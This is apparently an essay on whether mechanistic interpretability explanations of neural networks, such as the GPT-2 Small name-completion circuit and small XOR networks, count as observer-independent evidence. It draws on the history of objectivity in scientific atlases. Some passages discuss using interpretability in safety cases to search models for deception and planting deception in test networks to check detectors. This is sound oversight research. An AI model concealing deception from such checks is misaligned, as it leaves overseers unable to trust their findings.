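# Whether mechanistic explanations of neural networks can be observer-independent evidence

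## How a mechanistic explanation is produced and used as evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal parts of a neural network to explain what the network does. It produces mechanistic explanations, which identify the internal parts that produce a behaviour, what each part does and how they interact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) places these among a family of explanations common in biology and neuroscience, which explain a phenomenon by its parts and how they work together. Developers have begun to cite such work in their safety reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devotes part of one 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) to analyses of the model's internals.

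Suppose a developer reports that its researchers looked inside a new model for signs of deception and found none. A regulator, or a hospital considering the model, has to decide how much to rely on that report. There may have been nothing to find, the method may miss such signs, or the researchers may have seen a suspicious pattern and described it more mildly than another team would have. Reports of roughly this form already exist. Anthropic wrote that monitoring of its Mythos 5.1 model had found no long-horizon strategic deception, although that monitoring covered the model's conduct in use and not its internal activity.

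An outsider would like to know whether a different competent team, given the same network, would have reached the same explanation. If so, the finding is observer-independent in one sense. An observer here is whoever chooses the method, reads its output or names the result, and can be a person or an AI system. Scientists have used "objective" in several other senses, but this one is enough to start with.

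### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed in use. Its activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, which change with the input. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters, most of them weights. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one) and updates that list in each of its twelve layers. Every layer has twelve attention heads, which copy information from one token's list into another's, and a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. The network then uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every token that could come next.

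A researcher with a copy of the network can read any of these numbers exactly, but that doesn't show what the numbers are for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of finding out into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Individual neurons and attention heads, the obvious parts, make poor units because each often responds to several unrelated things.

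Many researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activity that they take to stand for something, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues point out that the field uses "feature" for both the pattern inside the network and the thing outside it. The distinction matters because researchers can measure the pattern but have to argue for what it stands for. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers think performs a particular task.

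Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few features. In a typical example, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) rewrites the 768 numbers at one point in GPT-2 Small using a dictionary of 12,288 features, of which about 32 are active on an average token. Training searches for the dictionary that rebuilds the original numbers with the least error. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size and how many features may be active at once.

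Training does not name the features, and naming 12,288 of them by hand would be tedious. So a program collects the texts that activate a feature, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common, called an automatic label. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes such set-ups, in which people still choose the experiments and the language model does the reading.

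None of this shows that a part matters to the output. Researchers test for that with activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy one part's activity from the second run into the first, let the rest of the calculation continue, and see how the output changes. A large change means the part carries something the output depends on. An unchanged output is harder to interpret. Haklay and colleagues warn that the part may have no influence on the answer, or that both inputs may have given it the same relevant information, so that the swap changed nothing relevant.

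### The name-completion circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain one small skill of GPT-2 Small from end to end. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network continues with "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification. The researchers, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, chose it partly because a person can write down a procedure that solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The work therefore began with a human choice that favoured a behaviour with a readable solution.

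The researchers next wrote 15 sentence templates, which a program filled in with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a hand-made list of common words. They also chose what to measure: the network's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. A computer then ran the network on 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 points on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same network on the same task, puts accuracy at only 79.7%. The difference is probably due to different prompts or a stricter definition of a right answer.

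Patching needs a second input to copy from. Wang's group used the same templates with three unrelated names, along the lines of "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name that indicates the answer. The choice of second input determines what the circuit can contain. Both kinds of sentence call for a name at the end, so the mechanism that works out that a name should come next behaves the same way in both, and the comparison cannot reveal it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that a researcher who wants that mechanism in the circuit should set activity to zero instead. Wang's group had tried zeros and found the results noisy. The two methods address different questions, and researchers cannot determine by calculation which question is the right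 one.

The patching itself was mechanical. The group used a refined version, path patching, which isolates the direct route from one part to another:

1. Run the network on the ordinary sentence and on the three-name sentence, and record all activations.
2. Rerun the ordinary sentence with every attention head frozen at its recorded value, except one, which gets its value from the three-name sentence.
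3. Record what now arrives at the chosen destination, such as the final scores or a later head.
4. Run the ordinary sentence once more with only that arrival altered, and measure how far the gap between the two names moves.

They repeated the procedure for each head, averaging the result over more than 200 sentence pairs. Swapping heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, the second the head) made the gap shrink sharply. Swapping 10.7 and 11.10 made it grow, so those two had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer. The group then made the first three heads the new destination, found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that fed them, and continued backwards towards the input.

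These effects range from large to tiny, so researchers have to decide where the circuit stops. When the researchers switched off all three main heads at once, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They kept eight of these substitutes, those with an effect above 2% that did not already belong to another group of heads, and said they chose the eight "arbitrarily". They reported that the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

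It can make a great deal of difference elsewhere. Elimadi gave GPT-2 Small some further training, had an algorithm rank its 32,491 connections by importance for the same task, and counted how many it took to recover a given share of the network's performance:

| Share of performance recovered | Connections needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 512 |
| 85% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 |

The last circuit is about half of the network. The algorithm does the counting, but a person picks the row.

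The last step was to group and name the heads. Measurements narrowed the options, but people made the decision. Wang's group sorted their 26 heads into seven classes by looking at where each head drew its information from and running a test suited to their guess about what it did. They guessed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copied names, so they calculated what each head would write if it read from a single name and nothing else. The same name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good support for the name "Name Mover Heads", but other names had less support. Only four of the eight "Backup Name Mover Heads" closely resembled the Name Movers, and one mainly copied the wrong name. For two other classes, the group listed checks they would have liked to run but had left out for lack of time.

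### Numbers, causes and words

The finished result has three layers, and an observer can accept one without accepting the next.

A mechanistic explanation starts with recorded numbers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the original gap. Anyone who runs the same code on the same weights and sentences should get the same figure, since only the person running it differs.

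The score depends on how it is measured, though. Miller and colleagues re-measured this circuit and found that cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the score, while patching in activity from other sentences instead of an average lowered it. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a substantially higher result than averaging before computing the percentage. Some variants gave scores above 100%. The seven earlier studies they compared had each used a different combination of such choices. Two teams can therefore report different scores without either having made a mistake, and they can find out why by comparing methods.

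The causal claim goes further, holding that these 26 heads, connected in this way, produce the behaviour. Observers may well disagree about that, but they can do more experiments. If the circuit does produce the behaviour, repeating the right name in an extra sentence ("Mary had a good day") should lead the network to make more errors. With the extra sentence, the network rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name instead did not have this effect.

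Another of the group's tests counted against their explanation. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network, expecting performance to fall about equally in both. It did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found removals that left the two 3.09 points apart, most of the original 3.56, so the network was using parts that the circuit leaves out. The group had also left the blocks of neurons alone throughout, and the network could not do the task with only the first block switched on. It seems that the heads matter in roughly the way described but that the description is incomplete. A separate question is whether a rival circuit could explain the behaviour equally well.

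Observers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about how to describe in words what a component does. Head 10.7, for example, lowers the score of the right answer. In 2022, Wang's group called it a "Negative Name Mover" and speculated that it helps the network hedge. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on ordinary web text. They found that when earlier parts of the network already predict a word that has appeared in the passage, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. They named this behaviour copy suppression and could account for 76.9% of the head's effect with it. The 2022 measurements still hold, and the older name describes copy suppression when the words available for copying are people's names.

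Head 9.9 has a similar history. Haklay and colleagues' survey of published circuits lists it as a "Name Mover" for the sentences about Mary and John and as a "Letter Mover" in a study of how GPT-2 Small completes acronyms. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which works from the weights alone, confirms that the three Name Movers copy names but finds that they also carry out many other relations, so the label is reasonable for the task but misleading as a description of the head's overall function.

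More data will not always settle such a dispute. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it reads from the token just before. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in 42% of cases. Two observers can accept that figure and still disagree about whether the name fits, because nobody has specified how often this must happen for a head to count as a previous-token head.

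### The finding in a safety case

In a safety case, a company sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that its system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. Under UK Ministry of Defence guidance, the evidence can include tests, analysis, operating history and expert judgment (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024).

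In such an argument, the developer's sentence about deception has to support a claim about how the model will behave. The recorded numbers might be the activity of some features over a set of test conversations, which a second team with access could check. The causal claim would be that these features drive deceptive answers when active, which patching can test. But somebody also has to decide which features stand for deception, perhaps by reading automatic labels, and they may exclude a feature labeled "role-play" or "tact" before anyone measures it. A report that the search found nothing depends heavily on that decision. People agree much less about what counts as deception than about the right answer in the GPT-2 Small study, which was a single word known beforehand.

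Feakins and colleagues make the broader complaint that safety cases for advanced AI tend to present a system as safe because its developer cannot find anything wrong with it. They note that aircraft makers appeal to engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than resting their case on test planes not having crashed. A clean interpretability report is open to the same complaint unless the developer can also show that the method finds deception in models where it has been deliberately planted.

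## The meanings of objectivity and their history in scientific atlases

A developer who calls a clean interpretability report objective might mean that the model really has no mechanism for deception, that the search followed a fixed procedure, that several teams agree on the result, that experienced people did the search, or that unrelated methods gave the same answer. People often confuse these claims. The historian Lorraine Daston, in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* (1992), calls current usage of the word "hopelessly but revealingly confused". She traces the confusion to several ideals that arose separately and came to share one name.

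### Five notions

The most demanding notion of objectivity is truth about facts that hold from no particular viewpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lays out the three steps by which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel arrived at it. We first realise that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. We then realise that the qualities that cause our perceptions also act on other objects and can exist when nobody perceives them, so their true nature need not resemble how they appear to us. Finally, we try to form an idea of that nature that depends on no viewpoint. Nagel called this the "view from nowhere". The British philosopher Bernard Williams called it the "absolute conception" and thought it should explain how both it and the partial views people start from are possible. If one person finds a room warm and another finds it cold, the room's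 temperature and some physiology explain both reactions.

But nobody can check a claim from this position. The sociologist Harry Collins described one version of the problem in 1985, using the disputed attempts of the 1970s to detect gravitational waves. To know whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether its results were correct, but to know that, they had to know whether the detector worked. Collins thought that careers, interests and hopes for future work helped to break the circle. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that physicists break it by reasoned judgment, for instance by calibrating the apparatus and ruling out sources of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that even if Franklin is right that these judgments were not arbitrary, he has not shown that the results reflect the facts alone.

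A result is objective in the procedural sense if anyone who carries out the same steps on the same material gets the same result. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas gives the example of a multiple-choice test. It doesn't matter who marks the test once there is an answer key, but somebody had to choose the questions and make the key. Douglas points out that a rigid procedure can therefore reflect values in the information it ignores and the thresholds it applies, even when no operator exercises any judgment.

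Intersubjective agreement is the degree to which separate observers, each free to use their own judgment, reach the same result on the same material. Douglas separates simple agreement, in which observers report what they see without conferring, from agreement that a group reaches by arguing. She thinks agreement is more impressive when no shared procedure pushed the observers towards it, since they had more ways to differ. Choosing the observers is a harder problem, because they need some competence, but a very high and uniform standard tends to select like-minded people, who may all have the same bias.

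Trained judgment is interpretation by people trained to recognise patterns that no written rule fully captures. Radiologists reading X-rays are the usual example. If the result is trustworthy, it is because of the reader's skill, which an outsider cannot inspect directly.

Convergence means that methods with different likely errors give the same result when applied to the same target. A birdwatcher who identifies a species by its colouring and again by its song has more reason for confidence than one who checks the colouring twice. Douglas cautions that the methods may share an unnoticed source of error, and that several distinct phenomena may combine to produce what looks like one result.

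### Why one kind of objectivity does not bring the others

Douglas distinguishes eight senses of objectivity, which she groups by what a person would have to examine to see whether a result has them.

| What one examines | Sense | When a result has it |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | People can reliably use it to bring about other effects |
| Dealings with the world | Convergent | Several independent approaches lead to it |
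| One person's reasoning | Detached | The person did not let wishes take the place of evidence |
| One person's reasoning | Value-free | No values entered the reasoning |
| One person's reasoning | Value-neutral | The person took a balanced position among competing values |
| A group's process | Procedural | Whoever follows the procedure gets it |
| A group's process | Concordant | Competent observers agree on it without discussion |
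| A group's process | Interactive | Participants reach it by arguing out their disagreements |

This list includes three of the five notions above. It omits trained judgment. Douglas also leaves out knowledge that is independent of all human knowers, because she sees no way to tell whether anybody has it. She suggests in passing that meeting non-human knowers and comparing their knowledge with ours might help. Language models are doubtful candidates because they learned from human writing.

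She argues that none of the eight senses reduces to another, though she examines only the most plausible of the 42 possible reductions between the three groups. Convergence doesn't require agreement among people, for instance, because one person working alone can approach a result by several methods. And a researcher who keeps personal wishes out of the work can still get unreliable results, because careful people make recording errors and trust faulty instruments. She hasn't ruled out every reduction, but anyone who wants to substitute one sense for another now has to justify doing so.

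She would drop the value-free sense of objectivity altogether. A researcher who treats wanting a model to be safe as evidence that it is safe has failed to be detached. But researchers can use values without ignoring evidence, for example by setting a search for deception to tolerate many false alarms because a miss would be worse.

The manipulable sense is the closest to activation patching and similar interventions. Douglas takes her example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that scientists stopped doubting electrons when they could use them to make images of other things. She warns against reading too much into such success, because biologists who can reliably manipulate a receptor in a cell don't doubt that it exists but may not fully understand what it does. Similarly, researchers who can switch off an attention head with predictable results may not fully understand its function.

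It is easy to find cases that fit only one of the five notions. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy gives the same wrong figure to whoever uses it. Nobody has exercised any skill or tried a second method, and friends who guess the weight by eye may all guess differently. They will agree about what the display reads, but that is not agreement about the weight. A shared illusion gives only agreement. Most people, asked separately, report that the moon is bigger near the horizon, but a ruler held at arm's length gives the same width in both positions.

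A radiologist who sees a fracture that every colleague misses, and cannot explain how, has trained judgment and happens to be right, but can offer no procedure, agreement or second method. The same skill may produce a confident mistake on another day. A lost hiker who estimates that a cliff is 300 metres away from an echo, and then gets the same distance from a map, has convergence without anybody else's opinion, though both estimates could be wrong by the same amount. A claim can also be true with none of these supports, as when a child correctly guesses that a sealed jar holds an even number of coins.

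Institutions have had to choose between these properties. Daston describes how the Paris Academy of Sciences repeatedly followed the mathematician Johann Bernoulli's instructions for making glowing barometers but failed to reproduce them. Its secretary blamed the oddity of nature rather than doubt so eminent a witness. The same academy was not persuaded by stacks of matching reports of falling meteorites, because the witnesses were illiterate peasants. The peasants were right, but the academy gave their agreement no weight because it had already decided who was competent to observe.

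### What scientific atlases were for

The best-known history of these ideals is *The Image of Objectivity*, in which Daston and Galison (1992) studied scientific atlases from the eighteenth century to the twentieth. They use "atlas" to mean a large illustrated volume of carefully chosen objects from one field, such as organs, plants, constellations or instrument readings.

Atlases standardised both the objects a science studied and the people who observed them. No two livers are alike, and anatomists cannot compare findings if each has a different liver in mind, so an atlas gave them a common example. Daston and Galison call such things "working objects" and think no science can do without them. Beginners learned from the plates which differences between livers were ordinary variation and which were signs of hepatitis, and experienced anatomists went back to them for a refresher. When a new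 instrument arrived, as X-rays did around 1900, everyone in the field had to learn again how to interpret what they saw.

An atlas maker therefore had to decide which specimen to show. Eighteenth-century atlas makers took pride in this choice. Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an atlas of the skeleton and muscles in 1747. To make it accurate, he cleaned and reassembled a skeleton and checked the position of its bones against a thin man who stood naked beside it. He then put up two grids of cord, one 4 feet from the skeleton and the other 40 feet from it, and placed his artist where the grids lined up, so that the artist could copy the skeleton square by square.

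The finished pictures show an improved version of that skeleton. Albinus had chosen a male of middle height and good proportions, and he had its remaining imperfections corrected in the drawing. He saw no conflict between this and exactness, since he wanted to show the human skeleton in general, which he thought a person could know only through long study of particular skeletons. The poet and naturalist Goethe took a similar view of his anatomical archetype, a general form from which he hoped to derive all animals. A single observation, he wrote, depends on the observer's mood, the light and a thousand other circumstances. He thought that working out the typical form from a long series of observations protected against subjectivity.

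The anatomists William Hunter and William Cheselden drew on individual specimens rather than idealising them, and neither was troubled that his own judgment shaped the pictures. Hunter's atlas of the pregnant womb (1774) showed thirteen individual bodies, and he claimed to have drawn each exactly as he saw it. Even so, he injected one womb with spirits to restore, as nearly as he could guess, the shape it had when the abdomen was first opened. Cheselden had his artists trace bones with a camera obscura, a box that projects an image onto a surface, as early as 1733. But he chose every specimen and pose himself, and sometimes corrected the copper plates by hand.

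### Photographs and self-recording instruments

By the later nineteenth century, many atlas makers had come to distrust their artists. An engraver might improve a line or slip in an allegory, so they traced photographs, measured the drawings, and welcomed printing methods that did away with the engraver. Daston and Galison argue that they then began to distrust themselves. Botanists and anatomists suspected that what they called typical was what their theories led them to expect. In 1869 the botanical illustrator Walter Fitch joked that an artist who drew an odd orchid correctly might upset some botanist's favourite theory.

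Mechanical objectivity was the ideal of removing the observer's judgment by letting a fixed procedure or machine produce the result. The French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey built instruments that drew the pulse, breathing and muscle contractions as curves, which he called the language of the phenomena themselves. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, tried to mechanise even the task of deciding what was typical. He exposed one photographic plate to the portraits of many convicted criminals in turn, hoping that a "type" would emerge without any influence from an artist's imagination.

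Some atlas makers knowingly gave up accuracy for mechanical objectivity. The pathologist Erwin Christeller admitted in 1927 that drawings had many advantages over photographs, and that his photographs rendered colour crudely, but he still preferred photographs as proof. He removed dust and cracks but left the torn edges of his tissue samples visible, because he thought it his duty to show the limits of the technique. In his 1901 atlas of the spinal cord, Alexander Bruce left off the lines and labels that would have shown readers where the cells were. Galison gives an earlier example in *Objectivity in Science* (edited by Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, 2015). In the 1850s the Leipzig physiologist Otto Funke drew the yellowed edges and bent corners that he saw through his microscope, although he knew that his lenses and sample had produced them.

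### Why somebody still had to choose

A camera can record a specimen without anyone's opinion of it, but someone still has to choose which specimen belongs in the atlas. If atlas makers had stopped choosing, they would have published many accurate individual cases that didn't help a student learn what a normal lung looks like. An atlas has to characterise its objects, which requires someone to judge what is typical, and mechanical objectivity ruled out that judgment. Atlas makers settled on what Daston and Galison call a "precarious compromise", in which they published many individual examples that together marked out the range of the normal, and left the reader to learn the difference between normal and abnormal.

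Rudolf Grashey's atlas of normal X-rays went through six printings between 1905 and 1939. Grashey avoided retouching and marked the few places where he had added a contour. But he knew that one picture could not show the limits of normal variation. He therefore gave prominence to rare but harmless variations, which he compared to wanted posters, so that a doctor who saw one in a patient would not mistake it for disease. Grashey needed a good deal of judgment to choose these variations, and doctors needed it to use them.

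Shortly before Grashey's atlas first appeared, American patients had begun to bring X-rays to court in malpractice suits. Surgeons complained that a small change in the position of the tube, the plate or the limb could exaggerate a deformity, and that judges and juries would believe the picture anyway. Some wanted witnesses to swear to how the equipment had been placed, and one preferred to rely on long experience instead of pictures. In 1900 the American Surgical Association advised its members to learn to read X-rays for themselves, as the argument had moved from whether a machine had made the image to who was competent to interpret it.

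By 1941 some atlas makers openly defended expert reading of images. Frederic and Erna Gibbs published an atlas of electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity as wavy traces. They wrote in the preface that the book would train the eye to make diagnoses from "subjective criteria". They recommended measurements and indices wherever possible, but held that an electroencephalographer's most valuable instrument was a "seeing eye", which comes from complete familiarity with the material. The physicist Patrick Blackett made a related argument in 1952 in the foreword to an atlas of particle tracks. He wrote that physicists had to study many photographs of known events because only someone who recognises all of them will notice a new one.

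In their 1992 essay, Daston and Galison treated the Gibbs preface as a case of atlas makers leaving judgment to their readers. In *Objectivity*, Daston and Galison (2007) called expert reading "trained judgment" and gave it a period of its own. The book's other two main ideals are truth-to-nature, which Albinus and Goethe pursued, and mechanical objectivity. Each of the three came with an idea of what a scientist should be. Albinus's contemporaries admired the sage who could see past appearances, and Christeller's admired self-restraint. The twentieth-century expert needed long training, which many people could get, rather than genius.

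### Each objectivity and the subjectivity it opposes

Daston and Galison conclude from this history that objectivity is a negative idea. People first come to see some part of themselves as dangerous, and then define objectivity as whatever keeps that part out. Daston and Galison compare subjectivity to a seal and objectivity to the wax that takes its imprint. So there will be as many kinds of objectivity as there are kinds of subjectivity that people have feared.

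The most important distinction here is between one person's quirks and the habits that all observers share. Nineteenth-century astronomers timed a star by pressing a button as it crossed a wire in the telescope. Impulsive observers pressed early and cautious ones late, each by a fairly constant amount, so an observatory could work out each person's error and subtract it. No such correction exists for a tendency that all observers have, such as tidying up what they see or reading human purposes into it. Mechanical objectivity was meant to counter these shared habits, and Daston and Galison think it was largely unrelated to personal quirks.

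Aperspectival objectivity, Daston's term for objectivity that opposes the quirks of individual observers, is the historical ideal closest to observer-independence. She traces it to eighteenth-century writing on taste and morals. David Hume advised critics to forget their friendships and circumstances when judging a work, and Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who weighs our interests against a stranger's. Scientists of that period had little use for the idea. They judged a report by the skill and character of the person who made it, and were proud of observing better than other people.

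That changed in the middle of the nineteenth century, when international journals, congresses and large laboratories had scientists constantly using results from people they had never met. They needed interchangeable observers. Daston acknowledges that this meant giving up some skill. A science of interchangeable observers has to discard one person's ability to see a faint glow that nobody else can see, just as it discards another's slow reactions, because both are individual quirks. Marey asked what use a physician's fine feel for the pulse was to science if the physician could not put it into words. Observers also stopped reporting details such as a head cold or a wobbly telescope, which were too particular to share widely but might have explained an odd reading.

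In their book, Daston and Galison treat trained judgment as a rival ideal to objectivity rather than a kind of objectivity. They argue that twentieth-century scientists adopted it because they no longer believed that they could or should remove interpretation. Ariga and Nakao, in a Japanese review of the book, likewise describe it as a separate virtue that arose in opposition to mechanical objectivity. *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016), which applies Daston and Galison's scheme to algorithms in expert professions, uses the term more loosely and calls all three ideals "forms of objectivity".

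This dispute is partly about words, but the historians' usage has the advantage of making it harder to present an expert's reading as if it had the authority of a mechanical record. When the Gibbses asked readers to trust a trained eye, they called its criteria subjective.

### Criticisms of the three-stage story

The sequence of three ideals is easy to criticise, and Galison himself introduces it with the word "oversimplifying" in *Objectivity in Science*. Hunter was portraying individual specimens a century before mechanical objectivity is supposed to have taken hold. Idealisation also persisted. Jan Golinski, reviewing Daston and Galison's book in *American Scientist* (2008), mentions that field guides to birds and plants still show composites rather than individual specimens. Galton used a camera to look for types that Albinus would have understood. Daston and Galison reply that later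 ideals joined earlier ones without replacing them. That is surely right, but it leaves only the weaker claim that scientists changed which ideal they felt they had to defend.

A more serious objection concerns the book's choice of evidence. Golinski admires the book and finds its main claim persuasive, but he observes that images are only one route to objectivity and that historians have shown statistical analysis to be just as important. The choice of route affects how objectivity is explained. Daston and Galison describe scientists struggling with their own temptations. The historian Theodore Porter, whose work Douglas and Daston both draw on, studied accountants, engineers and officials, and connected their fixed rules and numbers with the need for trust among people who were distant from or suspicious of one another. Porter's account better fits a developer reporting to a regulator,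 since a company may adopt a fixed procedure because outsiders don't trust it, whether or not its own researchers distrust themselves.

Daston and Galison present recording the torn tissue edges as self-denial. Pickstone (2009), in *The disunities of representation*, notes that chemists and physicists made discoveries by checking their accounts against accurate measurements and studying the "residuals", the small differences left over. Ambition might therefore lead a scientist to record what doesn't fit. Ariga and Nakao point out that Daston and Galison never clearly define "epistemic virtue", their general term for ideals of this kind. They suggest reading it as an attitude that people should adopt when they produce scientific knowledge.

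Philosophers can object that mechanical objectivity combines several ideas. Douglas finds three of her eight senses of objectivity in it: following rules to remove interpretation, personal restraint, and the belief that interpretation gets in the way of reliable results. Christeller relied heavily on rules and restraint in making his photographs, but more restraint could not establish whether they were more reliable than a good drawing.

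The argument about selection doesn't depend on dates or motives, so none of these objections affects it. Anyone who wants to teach others what a group of objects is like, but has too many to show them all, has to choose which ones to show.

### What there is to fear when the object is a network

Interpretability researchers also have to choose what to show, because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is far too large for anyone to absorb. They publish a selection of features and illustrate each with a handful of texts. If they pick the texts that activate a feature most strongly, they are doing something like what Albinus did. The reader sees the best specimens and may never learn how the feature usually behaves. Randomly chosen texts would represent the feature more faithfully but would probably be more confusing.

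If a developer reports that one feature in a model stands for deception, somebody might worry that "deception" is merely a human way of sorting the model's activity, with no corresponding mechanism in the network. The view from nowhere would address this worry if anyone could reach it. Adding more observers will not help much, since they may all use the same human category.

A different worry is that the developer's researchers steered the result. They would like the model to be safe, and they may have set aside inconvenient features. A fixed procedure is a good remedy, particularly if the researchers write down the rule for including features before they look at any. Automatic labelling further reduces their influence, but somebody still has to choose the texts and write the instructions, as somebody had to make the answer key.

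Agreement between teams guards against the quirks of a single team, such as carelessness or a fondness for one theory, but does much less to guard against habits the teams share. Daston and Galison list anthropomorphism among the temptations that nineteenth-century scientists tried hardest to resist, and it is an obvious danger with a system that writes fluent sentences about itself. Two groups that learned the field from the same papers, or two copies of the same language model, may both see a motive where there is only a pattern of words.

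People turn to trained judgment when they trust a rule less than the person applying it. A rigid search for deception by a model could count every lie told by a character in a story, a mistake an experienced researcher would notice. But interpretability may not have experts in the Gibbses' sense, because researchers who label features seldom get the kind of feedback that a reader of brain waves can get by finding out what later happened to the patient.

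Finally, the instrument may have produced the finding. If a sparse autoencoder divides a network's activity in a way the network doesn't use, every team that downloads it will see the same feature, follow the same steps and agree. Convergence addresses this problem because a method that doesn't rely on the autoencoder might expose the mistake. Radiologists of Grashey's time also checked for distortions in their X-rays by fixing metal tags to known parts of a skeleton and looking at where the tags appeared in the picture. Researchers can plant deception in a test network for the same purpose.

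## Whether a network contains one mechanism apart from its interpreter

Metal tags can expose a distorted X-ray because the patient has only one skeleton, and its position doesn't depend on the picture. A neural network may not have one mechanism in that sense. Several different mechanisms might fit everything anyone can measure, in which case the researcher chooses which one to report by taste.

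The argument that this is a serious problem goes as follows:

1. A mechanistic explanation is observer-independent evidence only if the facts about the network and the criteria researchers accept select it over its rivals.
2. Many incompatible explanations of the same network meet those criteria.
3. So the choice among them comes from the observer, and the explanation that ends up in the report is not observer-independent.

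A critic of this conclusion can question whether the explanations conflict, propose stricter criteria, or deny that evidence must single out one explanation. The strength of these objections depends on how many explanations there are and what they disagree about. Researchers can count the explanations for very small networks.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list their candidate explanations. They called an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if the evidence and the accepted criteria single it out from its rivals.

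Their main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A person could compute XOR in several ways. One is to check whether at least one input is 1, check whether both are, and answer 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another is to check for "only the left input" and for "only the right input", and answer 1 if either check succeeds. The two procedures always give the same answer but take different steps, so it seems that a network following one is not following the other.

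The group first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-2 Small. They tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it and running what was left, and 85 circuits got every answer right. For each of these, they then tried to label every neuron with a logic gate, a simple operation such as AND or OR, so that the labels were consistent with the neurons' activity and with one another. On average, a circuit could be labeled in 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

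The same numbers can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron's activity is low when both inputs are 0, middling when one of them is 1, and high when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts anything above low as "on", and an AND gate if only high counts. Its activity doesn't determine which threshold to use, and researchers can often label the later neurons to fit either choice.

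Other researchers start instead with an algorithm and search the network for it. They test a match by replacing the activity that supposedly holds one step of the algorithm with activity from another input, then checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The share of replacements that give the right output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux's group tested just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They could have tested many more algorithms, since there are 56 ways to write XOR with formulas of the depth they considered.

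The median number of explanations rose as the group widened the two middle layers from two neurons to five. It went from 38 to 910,000 when the group began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are too low because the group skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

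These are toy networks, though, and XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some random noise), so there are few chances to catch a wrong label. An explanation of how GPT-2 Small completes names has to work for thousands of sentences. The group's results give some support to the idea that harder tasks have fewer valid explanations: networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, although the decline levelled off at about four gates. The group also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, but those layers were about as small as the XOR network.

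Nobody has shown that the name-completion task has thousands of rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why. This seems fair, because the problem got worse with model size in every case they could count.

A better objection is that many of the explanations don't conflict. Two circuits that can each compute XOR alone may both be in the network. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over when researchers switch off the main ones, and researchers don't conclude from this that either set is imaginary. The two circuits conflict only if somebody claims that each is the network's only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible because they imply different causal routes from input to output, but a network can have more than one route.

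The AND and OR readings are harder to reconcile because they are based on the same evidence about the same neuron. But a researcher could accurately report that the neuron has three levels of activity without calling it either gate. The researcher has to choose between the readings only if the explanation must be in terms of gates.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

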